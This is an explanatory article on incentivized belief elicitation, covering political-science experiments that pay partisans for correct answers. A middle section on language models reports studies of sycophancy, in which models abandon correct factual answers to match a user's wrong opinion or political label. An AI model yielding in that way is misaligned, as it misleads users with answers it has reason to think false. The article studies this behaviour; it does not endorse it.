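# Incentivized belief elicitation for language models: testing whether a biased answer is a held belief

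## What is the difference between a biased answer and a biased belief?

Incentivized belief elicitation means asking people factual questions and rewarding correct answers. Political scientists use it when respondents may have a reason to say something other than what they believe, such as when they are asked whether the economy improved under a president they dislike. Large language models raise a similar doubt because their factual answers can shift when a prompt mentions a political side or the user's opinion. In both settings, the method depends on distinguishing a belief, which is what a person or model takes to be true, from a report, which is the answer given on one occasion.

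### The partisan gap

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, asked whether unemployment had got better, got worse or stayed about the same since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) recounts the political scientist Larry Bartels's finding that more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, against about 30% of strong Democrats. The pattern reversed under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. In 1996, 39% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans said the budget deficit had shrunk, although it fell from $255 billion in fiscal year 1993 to $22 billion in fiscal year 1997.

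The partisan gap is the difference between the average answers that supporters of rival parties give to the same factual question. The 1988 gap is unusually wide. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) cites a review of the factual questions about recent conditions that the same survey asked in presidential years from 1988 to 2008. The average gap was 15 percentage points and the median was 12. Gaps can be far wider on less precise questions. In January 2026, 49% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats rated the economy as excellent or good (Pew Research Center, 2026). No official figure determines whether the economy is "good", so researchers cannot mark such answers right or wrong, or reward correct ones. Work on incentives therefore uses mostly questions with checkable answers.

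### Belief, cheering and guesswork

Perhaps the two sides really believe different things. *The American Voter*, a classic 1960 study, described party loyalty as a "perceptual screen" that lets through what favours one's own side. On this account, Democrats in 1988 had noticed and remembered the bad news about jobs, and their false belief was sincere. Bartels interpreted the figures in much this way.

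A Democrat may instead have known that unemployment was down and said otherwise because "better" sounded like praise for Reagan. This is expressive responding, which means giving an answer you don't believe, to support a side or express an attitude. Many political scientists call it partisan cheerleading, and some use "expressive responding" more loosely, for any answer more partisan than what the respondent has perceived. The speed with which answers change after an election adds to the suspicion that some are expressive. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes University of Michigan data in which Democrats viewed the economy much more favourably than Republicans in November 2024, and much less favourably by the following April. The swing alone is weak evidence of expressive responding, since economic policy also changed in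 those months.

A biased answer can also be a guess. Few people remember the unemployment rate from eight years ago, so when an interviewer asks about it, they put an answer together on the spot. Bullock and Lenz call this congenial inference when it favours the respondent's party. A respondent may search her memory selectively and recall mostly facts that suit her side, or she may use a rule of thumb such as "give the answer that makes the other party look bad". She isn't lying, but she had no settled belief to report either.

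Such a guess can be hard to distinguish from a sincere belief. Bullock and Lenz imagine someone who is asked about inflation under Reagan and can recall only that he was a Republican. If she thinks Republicans generally govern badly, "inflation rose" is her honest best guess, and trying harder to be right might not change it. That guess can count as a belief under their definition, which treats a belief as a set of probabilities across the possible answers and says a person believes an answer when it gets more than half of the total. Someone at 51% and someone at 95% both believe the answer, but a small temptation could easily lead the first to say something else.

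Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, put that temptation into a simple model. A respondent chooses between two answers, one flattering to each party. Write p for the probability she gives to her own party's answer being the true one, and c for the pleasure she takes in giving it. An honest answer is worth its probability of being true, so the party answer is worth p + c to her and the other answer 1 − p. She gives the party answer whenever

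c ≥ 1 − 2p.

A Democrat who sees only a 30% chance that unemployment rose will still say it rose if c, her enjoyment of saying so, is at least 0.4. A Democrat who has no idea (p = 0.5) will say it rose even if she enjoys saying so only slightly, because she thinks both answers are equally likely to be true.

An accuracy incentive is anything that makes a correct answer more worthwhile to the respondent, such as money or an appeal to answer carefully. In the model, paying I for each correct answer raises the value of c needed for a party answer to (1 + I)(1 − 2p). With I = 1, the Democrat at 30% gives the party answer only if c, her taste for cheering, is at least 0.8. Otherwise she switches. According to Prior and colleagues, researchers hope to infer that a gap that survives the incentive probably reflects real differences in belief, while a gap that shrinks means the parties' beliefs are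 closer together than ordinary surveys suggest. In the early experiments of this kind, small payments roughly halved the gap.

Paying for correct answers may not separate insincere answers from held beliefs. In the model, a respondent who thinks both answers are equally likely (p = 0.5) can't raise her expected payment by switching, so she keeps giving the party answer however large the payment is. A good deal of the partisan gap that remains under payment may therefore reflect ignorance. Payment can shrink the gap by discouraging cheering, but also by making people search their memories more fairly. Bullock and Lenz accept that incentives can show how much motivated answering there is, and regard telling its types apart as the hard part.

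### The same pattern in language models

A few words in the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers, can bias its factual answers too. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 trivia and science questions, each with one short, checkable answer. The models were given each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with a wrong one, in wordings such as "I think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" All 14 models were most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one.

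Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to think or want. The word also covers flattery and excessive praise, but *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that these need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgment. Seo and colleagues measure sycophancy in factual answers more strictly. They take the questions that a model answers correctly when no opinion is present, and measure how often it gets them wrong after the user offers a wrong answer. Those cases most resemble the Democrat who knew that unemployment had fallen, because the model has already produced the right answer.

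Some of this yielding may be reasonable, because another person's opinion is evidence, and someone unsure of an answer has reason to listen to a person who sounds sure. The results partly fit this explanation. Wrong opinions lowered accuracy least when the user was "not very sure", and considerably more when the prompt attributed them to an expert in the field. But it made almost no difference whether users called themselves experts or said they were not, which is hard to explain if the yielding came from weighing testimony sensibly. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. That drop probably overstates the deference, because the question literally asks what "we" think, and the prompt has already said that "we" think X.

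Party labels also change models' answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no label in the prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43%. Most of these questions ask for opinions, so they resemble the unemployment question more in form than in substance. When a follow-up test asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time even if the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. A prompt without a label may therefore already push models toward Democratic answers, which would make it a poor baseline for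 comparison.

A third kind of push gives the model itself an identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a persona, which is a role the prompt assigns to the model, from the user's political identity and stated opinion. When a model is told to answer as a conservative Republican and gives a conservative answer, it has done what the prompt asked, and its answer is no more a lie than an actor's line. Party labels, user opinions and personas are all directional cues, meaning text that pushes a respondent towards a particular conclusion.

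Such cues do not always change a model's answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems in which the user revealed a political view before asking a question. All six systems sided with the user about pineapple on pizza. On climate change and the moral status of Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user. xAI's Grok did not, and it conceded the most to climate sceptics. The contrast with Seo and colleagues' trivia results may depend on how reliably a model can answer the question and how much effort its developer has put into the topic. A test of bias on a few famous controversies could easily miss a model whose answers shift on obscure facts.

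### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The model gets most of its factual knowledge from this text, and it also learns to imitate the people who wrote it, including those who were partisan, mistaken or joking. After pretraining alone, it does not reliably answer questions. In Timoneda's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

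Fine-tuning a language model on examples of questions with good answers teaches it to reply. A few thousand examples can be enough, because the model already has the information and only needs to learn that a question should be followed by an answer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a training reward, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings and supplies the scores. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree with users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence from 2023 that this stage can make sycophancy worse. The score can also come from a program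 that checks the answer against a key, in which case agreeing with a mistaken user earns no reward.

After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed during use, and only the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. The prompt often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer or another company places before the user's words. If a prompt promises ten points for a correct answer, that promise is a stated payoff. The model processes it as more text, which may change the answer but does not change the weights.

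### What "belief" can mean for a model

As a working definition, a model's belief is stable information that guides its answers. This does not imply that the model is conscious. In this sense, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it says so however the question is worded, uses the same information when planning a train journey, and does not drop it because a user prefers Lyon. Fuller criteria for attributing beliefs to models are disputed. The probabilities a model gives to its next words are at best a rough guide to its beliefs, because they measure how likely text is in its context, and a false sentence can be very likely when the prompt calls for one.

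Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of its answers is difficult, partly because a persona instruction can change the reading. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. On uncontroversial facts, the probes were right 94 to 99% of the time. The researchers then added the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican" and ran the same probes on disputed claims about subjects such as climate change and election integrity. Without the persona, claims that liberals usually endorse had mostly registered as true, but with it the typical one registered as false. The probes stayed largely accurate on ordinary facts.

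So the persona alters more than the final choice of words. Whether it alters the model's beliefs is less clear. The probes may be picking up what the character would call true, which the model has to track to play the character well, and Kozlowski and colleagues take the result as a warning about probes. On the working notion above, a reading that flips with a one-sentence instruction is too unstable to be a good candidate for a belief.

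The explanations for biased answers in people also apply to models, with some adjustment. A model may have learned a slanted claim from its training text and repeat it whatever the prompt contains, which is the closest thing to a biased belief. It may have the correct information but still give the wrong answer the user suggested. Or it may have no reliable information and base its answer on the cue, much as a voter who has never looked up the unemployment rate relies on a party label. All three can produce the same answer on a single occasion.

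Rewarding accuracy is said to distinguish biased answers from biased beliefs in people, but it may not do so in a model. Payment works on a partisan because she wants the money and already has whatever knowledge she will report. A model cannot spend a payoff stated in its prompt, and the offer may act as another cue about what the user wants to hear. A training reward does affect the model's answers, but it does so by changing the weights, which may also change the beliefs being tested.

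## What happened when partisans were paid for correct answers?

Two teams of political scientists ran the early experiments in which small payments roughly halved the partisan gap. They worked between 2004 and 2012 and used different questions, samples and ways of scoring bias. Bullock and colleagues based their experiments on a full version of their model of cheering, which also covers people who would rather admit that they don't know.

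### Whose answer can a payment change?

As in the simpler version, p is the probability that a respondent gives to her own party's answer being correct, c is the pleasure she takes in giving that answer, and I is the payment for a correct one. Call her party's answer the congenial answer and the other one the rival answer. If the survey also lets her say "don't know", two more quantities matter:

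- V is the satisfaction of admitting ignorance instead of saying something false.
- D is the payment, if there is one, for saying "don't know".

All but p are measured in the same unit, which is what it is worth to her, without any payment, to give an answer she is sure is true. Payment adds I times the probability of being correct, so her three options are worth:

- congenial answer: (1 + I)p + c
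- rival answer: (1 + I)(1 − p)
- "don't know": V + D

She chooses whichever is worth most. Comparing the first two gives the same cutoff for cheering as before, c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p). "Don't know" beats the rival answer when V + D is greater than (1 + I)(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > 1 − (V + D)/(1 + I).

It beats the congenial answer when

c < V + D − (1 + I)p.

The 2013 working paper gives this last cutoff as the quotient (V + D)/((1 + I)p), which looks like a slip because it does not follow from the paper's own values.

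Suppose c = 0.3 and the respondent thinks the congenial answer has a 0.40 chance of being right. Without payment, the congenial answer is worth 0.40 + 0.3 = 0.70 to her and the rival answer 0.60, so she gives the congenial one. With a payment of I = 1, the congenial answer is worth 0.80 + 0.3 = 1.10 and the rival answer 1.20, so she switches to the rival.

If she instead sees a 0.45 chance that the congenial answer is true, the same payment makes that answer worth 1.20 and the rival answer 1.10. She keeps cheering, even though she thinks the rival answer is more likely to be true. Bullock and colleagues set V = 0.5 and D = 0.75, which makes a "don't know" option worth 1.25, so she would choose it over both answers. The respondent at 0.40 would also choose it over the rival answer, so paying for "don't know" removes some honest guesses along with the cheering.

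For someone with this taste for cheering, a payment of I = 1 changes the answer only if p lies between 0.35 and 0.425. Below 0.35 she gives the rival answer without being paid, and above 0.425 she gives the congenial answer despite the payment. Tripling the payment raises the upper limit only to about 0.46, and no payment raises it to 0.5. Payment therefore changes the answers only of people who think their party's answer is probably wrong.

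Bullock and colleagues point out that a partisan gap can remain for three reasons even when respondents are paid for correct answers. Democrats and Republicans may believe different things. Some may enjoy cheering for their party more than they want the money. Others may be so unsure of the answer that switching would hardly improve their chance of being paid. Paying for "don't know" is meant to identify these uncertain respondents by offering them a sure gain instead of a roughly even chance of being paid. But some may still give the congenial answer, which at p = 0.5 and c = 0.3 is worth 1.30, compared with 1.25 for "don't know".

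### A raffle ticket for each correct answer

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008, as part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of American adults. They randomly divided 626 people into a paid and an unpaid group, and analysed the 419 who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds for each question and no "don't know" option. In the paid group, each correct answer entered the respondent in a drawing for a $200 Amazon gift certificate. The researchers told this group that the average chance of winning was about 1 in 100.

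Ten of the questions touched on party politics, covering inflation, unemployment and the deficit under George W. Bush, American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, Bush's popularity, and the ages of Barack Obama and John McCain. The researchers scored every answer from 0, the most favourable to Republicans, to 1, the most favourable to Democrats, and measured the gap between the two parties' average scores. Among participants who were not paid for correct answers, the widest gap was .239, on whether fewer American soldiers had died in Iraq in the first half of 2008 than in the preceding six months. There was almost no gap on the deficit, because 88% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans correctly said that it had grown.

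The main analysis used the eight questions that showed a clear partisan gap in the unpaid group. The average gap on these questions was .118 without payment and .053 with it, a fall of 55%. The gap was smaller with payment on all eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only one when each was tested separately. The researchers selected the questions using the same unpaid group that served as the baseline, which probably exaggerates the effect somewhat because a few of that group's gaps will have been wide by chance. The exaggeration is unlikely to be large, since they kept eight of the ten questions.

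If a perfect score doubled a respondent's chance of winning the prize, each correct answer was worth only about 17 cents. Bullock and colleagues infer that more than half of the partisan gap may come from people who value cheering for their party at less than that.

Payment also gives respondents a reason to look up the answers, which would narrow the gap without revealing anything about belief. The 20-second limit made this difficult. To check for it, the survey included two placebo questions that hardly anyone could answer without help, one about the price of gold on January 18, 1980, and one about the year Bangladesh became independent of Pakistan. Paid respondents did no better than unpaid ones, with about 1% of each group getting the gold price right and 3% the year of independence. Unpaid Democrats gave a higher gold price than unpaid Republicans, by .11 of the scale. Supporters of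 the two parties can evidently differ on a question with no obvious partisan content, so not every gap is a sign of cheering.

Payment also weakened the link between people's factual answers and their votes. A shift of one standard deviation towards the Democratic answers was associated with a 22-point higher chance of supporting Obama among unpaid respondents, but a 13-point higher chance among paid respondents. Ordinary surveys may therefore exaggerate how much voters' views of the facts affect their choice of candidate, because party loyalty influences both answers.

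### Paying people to say "don't know"

Bullock and colleagues recruited people for their second experiment in the spring of 2012 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analyzed responses from 795 partisans in three groups. A control group of 89 received a flat 50 cents for answering the questions. Another 327 people were paid for each correct answer, with the amount set at random between $0.10 and $1. The remaining 379 got the same offer and could also earn 20% to 33% of the payment for a correct answer by ticking "don't know".

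Respondents answered by dragging a marker along a numbered line, for example from −2 to 4 percentage points for the change in unemployment under Bush. An answer counted as correct if the marker overlapped the true figure. Everyone first answered five questions with no mention of payment for accuracy. The researchers then announced the payments and asked seven more questions, five repeated and two new. They again set a time limit and included a placebo question, this time about how many home runs the baseball player Mickey Mantle hit in 1961. Afterwards, they asked respondents whether they had looked anything up and promised that the answer would not affect the bonus. Only 20 of the 795 admitted that they had.

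The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was .145 in the control group, .058 among those paid for correct answers (60% smaller), and .028 among those also paid for "don't know" (80% smaller). On the question about unemployment under Bush, gaps of this size would mean that the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers differed by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the control group had only 89 people. In the answers that all the groups gave before hearing about payment, the partisan gap averaged only about .09 across the ten questions analyzed. Against that baseline, payment for correct answers would have cut the gap by about a third, and payment for both kinds of answer by about two-thirds. Bullock and colleagues preferred the control group as a baseline because people may answer differently when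 they see a question again.

Paying ten cents for a correct answer produced most of the reduction in the partisan gap. The estimated gap was .063 when a correct answer paid $0.10 and .029 when it paid $1, a difference only barely distinguishable from chance. The gap also didn't shrink steadily as payments rose, and was wider at $0.75 than at $0.10. If a strong desire to cheer for their party were the main obstacle to correct answers, larger payments should have narrowed the gap considerably more than small ones. The researchers' estimate that the gap disappears with a $1 payment for a correct answer and a 33-cent payment for "don't know" comes from adding two separately estimated effects.

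When "don't know" earned a payment, 48% of answers were "don't know", compared with 15% in another group that could choose it but earned nothing extra for doing so. The payment rates suggest that many respondents knew very little. The marker covered up to a sixth of the line, so a random guess had about a 17% chance of being correct. Someone who could rule out a fifth of the line would have had a 21% chance, and would on average have earned more by guessing than by saying "don't know" for 20% of the payment for a correct answer. Yet 46% of answers were still "don't know" at that rate. This calculation assumes that people care only about their average earnings. A cautious person, or one who likes being candid, might say "don't know" despite knowing a little more.

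The fall from .058 to .028 came from people withdrawing party answers that they could not support, and it does not show that the two parties agreed on the facts. Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" the same score whichever party the respondent supported, reasoning that anyone who says it has passed up a chance to help her side. Scoring 48% of the answers identically would by itself reduce a gap of .058 to about .030, if the people who chose "don't know" had been as partisan as the rest. Judging by their earlier answers to the same questions, they had been about as divided as everyone else and somewhat less accurate.

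Payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers but did not make the answers more accurate on average. An appendix to the working paper measures how far answers were from the truth, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was .28 both in the control group and among those paid for correct answers. If respondents had known the right answers and misreported them to cheer for their party, payment should have made some answers more accurate. Bullock and Lenz therefore consider the case for cheering weaker, though still plausible, when incentives only narrow the gap than when they also raise accuracy. Mistaken beliefs shared by both parties would produce this result, and so would guesses that became less partisan but no better informed.

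The results also give little support to the idea that paid respondents gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If Republicans had assumed that academics prefer liberal answers and moved towards the Democratic side for the money, payment should have narrowed the gap more when the correct answer favoured Democrats. Bullock and Lenz looked at the seven questions from these experiments whose correct answers clearly favoured one party. Payment narrowed the gap by 12 points when the correct answer favoured Republicans and by only 7 points when it favoured Democrats.

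Bullock and colleagues published the study in a journal in December 2015. The published gaps, which Malka and Adelman list in *Expressive Survey Responding*, match those in the working paper. The published version also included a replication with 593 partisans in a national online survey in late 2012, using a single question about the change in unemployment during Obama's first term. The unpaid gap was much wider here, at 36.6% of the scale. Paying for correct answers reduced it by 13.2 points, and paying for both correct and "don't know" answers reduced it by 22.2 points. Only 9% of respondents took the "don't know" payment. They could account for all of the additional 9-point reduction only if nearly all of them would otherwise have given the most extreme answer for their side. Widespread, admitted ignorance therefore explains less in this sample than it did on Mechanical Turk.

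### Two dollars or a polite request

Prior and colleagues asked only about the economy and counted errors instead of comparing party averages. They ran two experiments, in autumn 2004 and spring 2008, using national samples recruited at random by telephone. Each survey had five questions, on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance, with no "don't know" option. In 2004 a random group received $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 one group received $2 for each correct answer, and another was unpaid but read an accuracy appeal, a request to answer as accurately as possible.

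Because Bush was president in both years, an error that made the economy look better than it was counted as congenial for Republicans, and one that made it look worse counted as congenial for Democrats. Prior and colleagues define partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. Someone who knows nothing and guesses evenly in both directions has no bias on this measure, however wrong the answers are. The researchers report that using other cutoffs for how close an estimate must be to count as correct did not change the findings.

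Across both studies, 39.6% of unpaid answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points, just over half as large. Congenial errors fell by about 5 points and correct answers rose by about 4. The estimated reduction in bias is imprecise, with a margin of error ranging from almost no reduction to about 10 points. Respondents had 60 seconds per question in 2004 and 45 in 2008, with an extension if they had not yet answered, so they could have looked up answers. But excluding slow answers, or respondents with fast internet connections, made no significant difference.

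Respondents who received the accuracy appeal read that the questions had right and wrong answers and then, in red type, that "it is really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". Like those offered money, they were also promised a summary of how many they got right. The table gives the 2008 results for partisans whose questions did not mention the president.

| Group in 2008 | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
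|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Accuracy appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, at practically no cost, but with around 200 to 250 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The appeal also left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. About half of the fall in bias came from fewer congenial errors and half from more uncongenial ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that people who try to be accurate sometimes overcorrect: they distrust their first partisan guess and err in the other direction. A smaller bias score can therefore mean that people's errors are more balanced, even if they know no more.

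Other attempts to reduce bias by asking for accurate answers have been less successful. Bullock and colleagues included such an appeal in their 2008 survey, and Malka and Adelman report that it had no effect on the gap between the parties. Bullock and Lenz cite two later experiments on political rumours in which brief appeals also had no clear effect. The appeal in the study by Prior and colleagues may have worked better because it came with the promise of a score, or because of the subject, since a rumour about a politician invites partisan cheering more openly than a question about the national debt. On this evidence, money reduces bias more dependably than appeals for accuracy.

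A manipulation check tests whether respondents noticed the incentives, and is separate from the test for bias. Prior and colleagues used the median time people spent on a screen in 2008, which was 9 seconds with no incentive, 22 with the appeal and 30 with the money. They report these times in a note to the wording of the instructions. If the times refer to the instruction screen, they show that people read the additional text, but not that they thought longer about the unemployment rate.

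For a random half of the 2008 respondents, the questions mentioned President Bush. Prior and colleagues expected this to make people more partisan, and bias did rise slightly. Incentives had about half as much effect on these respondents as on the others, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that naming a president makes incentives less effective. The experiments by Bullock and colleagues also count against that idea, because many of their questions named a president and payment still reduced the partisan gap on some of them. On unemployment under Obama, for example, the gap in the Mechanical Turk study was .293 in the control group and .083 among those paid for correct answers.

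Incentives reduced bias more among people with a clear reason to favor their party. By 2008 many Republicans were unhappy with Bush and may have had mixed feelings about crediting him with a good economy. When Prior and colleagues excluded Republicans who disapproved of his economic record and the few Democrats who approved of it, the bias without incentives was larger, and incentives reduced it by more.

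The effect also depended on how much people knew about politics, which the 2008 survey measured on a 13-point scale with unrelated questions. Without incentives, more knowledgeable partisans gave more correct answers, but their errors favored their own party more. Earlier researchers had found this pattern puzzling, because well-informed people should be harder to mislead about the economy. With incentives, the link between knowledge and bias disappeared. Much of the bias among knowledgeable partisans therefore seems to arise when they answer the question, rather than from a distorted picture of the economy.

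Incentives made no difference among the least knowledgeable partisans, as the model of Bullock and colleagues would predict. These respondents may have wanted the money and tried to be fair without knowing which way to change their answers. Prior and colleagues think that paying for "don't know" answers might have reduced bias in this group too.

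## Do people who keep the partisan answer really believe it?

Political scientists have disputed whether the half of the partisan gap that payment removed in the early experiments was cheering, and whether the half that stayed was belief. Some have looked for questions that only an insincere person would get wrong. Others have tried payments and appeals on rumours, election fraud and the pandemic, where partisan answers were often harder to shift.

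### Two photographs of a crowd

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a far smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults about a photograph of each crowd (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017).

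Half of the sample had to say which picture came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% got it wrong, compared with 21% of nonvoters and 8% of Hillary Clinton voters. Many of these errors could be honest, because someone who had never seen the pictures and trusted the White House would match the bigger crowd to Trump.

The other half saw the same pictures and answered a simpler question, "Which photo has more people?" Of the Trump voters, 15% chose the picture with fewer people, against 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. People could answer correctly by looking at the pictures, without remembering the news or trusting anyone. Inattentive people will sometimes click on the wrong picture, but they should do so at about the same rate whoever they voted for, and the nonvoters' 3% roughly estimates that rate. That leaves about 12% of Trump voters who very probably saw which crowd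 was larger and chose the smaller one anyway.

Malka and Adelman stress that a strong majority of Trump voters gave the right answer. But the 15% who gave the wrong one may understate how many were willing to answer wrongly to support Trump, because only people who recognised the photographs could use them that way. Consistent with this, the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 9 points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one, who had presumably seen more of the news coverage.

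Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the test in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* because Schaffner and Luks had not registered their analysis in advance. They surveyed 1,018 people in October 2019, more than two years after the controversy, and found the same pattern with a smaller difference between the parties. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, reports that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. Neither survey could detect cheering by Democrats, because the true answer favoured their side.

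Voting records provide another check. After Trump attacked postal voting as prone to fraud, many of his supporters in Florida continued to vote by mail but said in a survey that they usually voted in person. Forgetting could explain some of these answers, but people rarely forget how they usually vote, so some partisans do knowingly give false answers. It is harder to establish how common this is on other subjects, because few political questions have answers that respondents can see in front of them or that researchers can check against a person's record.

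### Rumours, a stolen election and a pandemic

Malka and Adelman describe experiments that the political scientist Adam Berinsky published in 2018 on rumours about Obama's religion and about government involvement in the September 11 attacks. Berinsky tried several non-monetary ways of encouraging honest answers, but none changed the share of people who gave the false answer that suited their party.

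Paying for correct answers is a poor way to test belief in rumours of this kind, because someone who thinks the government is lying about the attacks will expect researchers to mark the official account as correct. The money would reward her for repeating a story she rejects. An appeal for honesty avoids this problem, but people who enjoy cheering for their side can ignore it without penalty. Berinsky's results could therefore mean either that people sincerely believed the rumours or that the appeals were too weak to stop them from pretending.

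Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used several methods to test whether people who say fraud decided the 2020 election believe it. They asked some people to be honest, and gave others a chance to express a related sentiment so that they would not need to use the fraud question to express it. They also ran a list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random group gets the fraud claim as an extra statement. If that group agrees with 2.3 statements on average and everyone else with 1.9, about 40% of people accept the fraud claim, and nobody has had to admit to it individually.

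Respondents could also bet on predictions that stemmed from the fraud claim. A person who only pretends to believe the claim should be reluctant to lose money on it. Graham and Yair found minimal evidence of expressive responding and concluded that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim believed it. But only about half of these believers were confident that it was true.

In a 2021 study that Malka and Adelman review, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid for correct answers on other divisive subjects, such as the scientific consensus on global warming and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the partisan gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points without payment, and payment reduced the gaps by about a third on average. Malka and Adelman contrast this with the larger proportional reductions in the early experiments, where the unpaid gaps in the main studies were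 only 9 to 15 points. The comparison is less favourable to their case in absolute terms, because a third of a 30- to 50-point gap is 10 to 17 points, more than payment removed in most of the early experiments. Divisive questions may attract both more cheering and more sincere disagreement.

Peterson and Iyengar asked five questions about the origins, risk factors and consequences of COVID-19, and found partisan gaps of up to 50 points. Paying $0.25 or $1 per correct answer did not narrow these gaps. On other subjects in the same study, including immigrant crime and voter fraud, the average gap was 32 points, and it shrank by 9 points with the $0.25 payment and by 6 with the $1 payment.

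A group led by the economist Hunt Allcott asked Americans in April 2020 to predict the month's confirmed COVID-19 cases. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans did, and paying for accuracy did not narrow the gap. Mobile phone location data showed that people in Republican-voting counties also practised less social distancing, which is consistent with really believing the danger was smaller. In the same survey, however, paying for accuracy greatly reduced the partisan gap in predictions of how many Americans would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic. Respondents apparently answered sincerely about the virus but shaded their answers about the president's popularity to favour their own party.

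### Claims that nobody has heard before

Partisans may have heard some of these claims so often that they came to believe them. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) therefore used claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before. The researchers took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, wrote a tweet-length summary of each, and altered half of the summaries to contradict the evidence. American liberals and conservatives then judged each message true or false. The researchers measured bias as how much more often people accepted congenial messages than uncongenial ones.

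Participants who gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each wrong one showed about a third less bias than participants paid a flat fee. Stein and colleagues then raised the stakes to $1.50 per message with a new sample from a different recruitment platform, and bias was 22% lower than without the incentive. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each, or 57% of their bonus, so they had considerable reason to drop any answer they knew to be false.

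Unsure participants might still have used their ideology as a tiebreaker. To test this, Stein and colleagues let people rate a message false at no risk. In the strictest version, rating a message true earned $0.50 if it was true and cost $1.50 if it wasn't. For someone who gives the message a probability p of being true, accepting it pays on average only if

0.50p > 1.50(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 0.75. Bias fell by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones under these terms. In the most generous version, where accepting a message paid on average for anyone more than 25% sure, the reductions were 27% and 36%.

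If tiebreaking had caused most of the bias, the strict terms should have removed most of it. Stein and colleagues conclude that people formed confident beliefs in line with their ideology about claims they had only just read. The strength of that conclusion depends on how well participants understood the stakes, since someone who ignores the penalty may accept a message when only 55% sure. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute most of the remaining bias to pretence.

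### How payment can change an honest answer

The part of the gap that incentives remove need not have been insincere either. Malka and Adelman call an answer insincere only if the respondent privately believes something else or knows that she doesn't know the answer. By that standard, they consider the evidence for insincerity on divisive questions limited and ambiguous. An incentive can also change a respondent's answer even if she is sincere both with and without it.

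Congenial inference, the biased guesswork that Bullock and Lenz describe, shows how. Suppose a survey in 2024 asks a Republican whether unemployment has risen under Joe Biden, a Democrat. Without payment, she might reach her answer like this:

1. She has never memorised the figure, so she has to work out an answer.
2. Her low opinion of Biden brings bad news to mind first, such as a shop that closed in her town.
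3. After a few seconds she has enough to answer the question and stops thinking.
4. She concludes that unemployment rose, and says so.

With a dollar at stake, she continues past the third step. She remembers that her nephew found a job within a week and that local employers keep advertising for staff. She now concludes, and answers, that unemployment fell. Both of her answers match what she thought when she gave them, but the survey records the same change as it would for a cheerleader who had known all along that unemployment was down.

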